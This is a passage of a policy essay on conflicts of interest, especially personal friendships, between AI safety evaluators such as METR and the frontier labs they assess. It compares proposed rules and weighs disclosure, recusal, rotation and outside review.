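METR promises to disclose conflicts and also has a rule for its staff: "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info." If this covers private conversations, an evaluator who hears from a friend over dinner that the friend's lab skipped a test can't mention it in public. The rule protects the friend's job and METR's access. The evaluator could still use the tip to ask a better question in her next assessment, but the public wouldn't benefit until METR released its report.

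METR's secrecy also makes conflicts harder for colleagues to spot. When METR works on an unreleased model, only the researchers involved know which company made it, and they use a codename. A colleague who knows that one of them is dating an engineer at that company wouldn't know to object. METR needs at least one person who knows both the assignments and the relationships.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, whereas METR takes no money from the labs. Both organizations could avoid this financial conflict by refusing payment, but it is much harder for an evaluator to give up a friend.

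The labs' published conditions are also mostly about money. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it, and sharing a flat with an Anthropic engineer would break neither condition. A lab could ask its staff to declare friendships with the evaluators it lets in, then choose other employees to brief those evaluators or comment on their drafts. This would be easy for the lab, since it has thousands of employees and METR has few evaluators.

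### Proposals from 2026

Lawmakers are starting to require independence but have not settled what it means. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 under which organisations can earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes both laws and suggests how such organisations should work.

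*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of whole companies. It also describes AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that METR helped write.

| Proposal | Money and employment | Personal ties |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Pay must not depend on the results | Covered only if they count as "potential conflicts of interest", which evaluators must disclose |
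| Brundage and colleagues | No shares for lead auditors; public registers of affiliations and stakes; cooling-off periods | No specific rule for friends |
| Charnock and colleagues | Cooling-off periods before joining the lab or a competitor | Disclosure of relevant personal conflicts; rotation to limit familiarity |
| Kalkar and colleagues | No advisory work for companies under evaluation; a separate fund pays evaluators | Recusal if an immediate relative holds shares |

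Only Charnock and colleagues deal with friendship directly, warning that evaluators may soften findings if they "develop close relationships" with a developer's staff. Kalkar and colleagues describe the problem more fully but don't offer a rule for it. They quote other researchers on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab employees, who often share networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. The recusal rule they endorse depends on shareholdings, so an evaluator could assess a company if their wife had sold her shares in it, or if they had shared a house with its chief executive for years. They call for more research into how to measure political and ideological conflicts.

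People who would have to follow some of these rules helped to write them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has three authors who work at METR and two who work at Apollo Research, and it shares four authors with *Embedded Assessments*, which has eight. They know the practical difficulties, but they also have an interest in rules that their own colleagues could satisfy. Both papers warn that strict exclusions would leave too few experts. That may well be true, but the writers' own interest makes it harder to rely on their word. Kalkar and colleagues, who come from other organisations, agree that the pool is small but put more weight on enlarging it.

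### Whether disclosure helps

Most of these rules depend on disclosure, which can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of the coins in a jar, using suggestions from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was high, and they exaggerated more when the students knew about this incentive. Those students discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than students who had not been told. The researchers suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the students had been warned, and that they also tried to offset the discount they expected.

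Suppose an evaluator with friends at a lab scores its safety practices 2 points too high, and readers who don't know about the friendships accept the score. If disclosing the friendships leads her to score the lab 4 points too high instead, and readers subtract only 1 point, their estimate is 3 points too high rather than 2. Disclosure helps only if readers subtract more points than it adds to her score.

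But the advisers were paid to mislead. An evaluator with a friend at a lab usually wants to get the answer right, and she knows that other experts will read her report. She might even become stricter to prove that the friendship hasn't influenced her. I worry less that evaluators will feel free to exaggerate than that readers won't know how much to discount the evaluators' findings. The students knew which adviser had an incentive and in which direction, while METR's readers know only that some of its staff have strong social ties to some companies.

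In later experiments, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict, because many then preferred to have nothing to disclose. This is a good argument for disclosing shares and fees, which people can give up. A rule that encouraged evaluators to drop their friends would be unpleasant and probably useless, but evaluators could turn down assignments that involve those friends. If METR had to state the relevant ties in each report, its managers would have a reason to choose evaluators with fewer of them.

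Disclosure can also be more specific than METR's. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has several authors from Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs. Its conflict statement identifies the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business. Peer reviewers received the statement before they started, and had to judge whether the study's methods or recommendations favoured the authors with conflicts.

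Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing unnamed research which they say shows that reviewers become more critical when they know about authors' conflicts. But in a randomised trial at a medical journal, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) found that giving reviewers the authors' disclosures made no detectable difference to their ratings. Asking reviewers a pointed question about a conflict may work better than mentioning it. Gekker and colleagues' statement covers only financial and institutional relationships, so it doesn't show how they would have handled a friendship.

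If an evaluator has friends at the lab, METR could ask a reviewer who has none there to read the evaluator's passages and raw notes side by side. If the notes were much harsher than the report, the reviewer could ask why. Readers wouldn't have to guess how much to discount the report because of the friendship, and the friend's name could stay private.

### The privacy objection

Publishing a relationship exposes both people, though only one of them chose to judge a lab. The other may be an engineer who has no say over the assessment and doesn't want strangers to know whom he lives with or is dating. People can also keep bringing up a published relationship long after it ends, as they did with Christiano's old shared house.

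Publishing disclosures could also leave managers less informed. Suppose 20 evaluators have relevant ties, and 18 would report them if only their manager saw the list. If the list were going on a website, perhaps ten would, and the manager would not know to reassign the other eight. Open Philanthropy's present arrangement avoids this problem.

One reader of the fund's draft said that Open Philanthropy's silence made them trust its work significantly less, since any of its decisions might be biased. The reader added that Open Philanthropy mainly advised a very small number of people, who could presumably ask for private details, whereas the fund's donors relied on what it published. METR is in the same position as the fund, because regulators, journalists and the public use its reports but cannot see its internal list.

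A sensible compromise would be to publish the kind of tie and what METR did about it, without names. For example, METR might write that one of its three investigators had a close friend on the team that built the monitoring system, and that she did not work on that part of the investigation. The field is so small that many people could guess who she was, but most of them would already know about the friendship. A determined reporter might also work it out, so METR should ask both friends before publishing.

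### Choosing a remedy

Recusal is the obvious answer for a spouse, partner, close relative or housemate. These ties are strong and fairly rare, and outsiders don't need to know the reason for the recusal. Close friendships are harder to handle because they are so common. The rules could reasonably leave out acquaintances, since they made little difference in Waytz and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose an evaluator employs 30 people, each with ten close friends drawn at random from the field, and one in ten people in the field works at the lab it is assessing. About ten of the 30 will have no close friend at the lab (0.9^10 = 35%). If a third of the staff have the right skills, only three or four of those ten will be qualified. That is enough for a team the size of the Hugging Face investigation but not for the six people METR placed at Anthropic. The evaluator could fill the remaining places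 with people who have one friend in a distant department, and give those with no close friend at the lab the final say on the report.

Rotating evaluators is a good way to handle friendships that begin at work. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, which make such friendships more likely, and they note that each replacement has to learn the lab's systems. With six evaluators at a lab, METR could replace two every four months, so that each served a year and four always had at least four months' experience. But if METR then moved them on to OpenAI and later to Google DeepMind, it would eventually have evaluators with friends at every lab. Some staff should never work inside a lab, so that they can review the findings of those who do, a kind of review that Charnock and colleagues suggest.

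A cooling-off period delays a move between a lab and an evaluator. It reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it does little about friendship, which can easily outlast a one-year ban. Evaluators who couldn't join a company they had assessed or any of its competitors would also lose most of their best-paid options, and some would refuse the job. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where a long ban would shut out too many people, recent lab employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could be a mere front for the subcontractor, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

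Using reviewers from outside the community is the only one of these remedies that addresses shared beliefs as well as friendship. But outsiders need time to learn how a lab works. METR found some weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of the company's systems. An outsider might never have found them, but could still judge whether Anthropic had fixed them quickly enough or should have launched a model before fixing them.

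Outsiders can have other conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Accenture's consultants probably have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's staff do, but their firm has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies no longer choose and pay their own evaluators. A separate administrator would collect the money and assign the work, and it could check for personal ties before each assignment.

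They also propose adding simulated cases to evaluators' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do, so that evaluators don't know when they are being tested. This could measure leniency towards friends as well as skill. An oversight body could send evaluators an invented safety argument with a known flaw, telling some that it came from one lab and the rest that it came from another. The test would have to use documents, because an evaluator working in Anthropic's office would soon find out that the model it described didn't exist.
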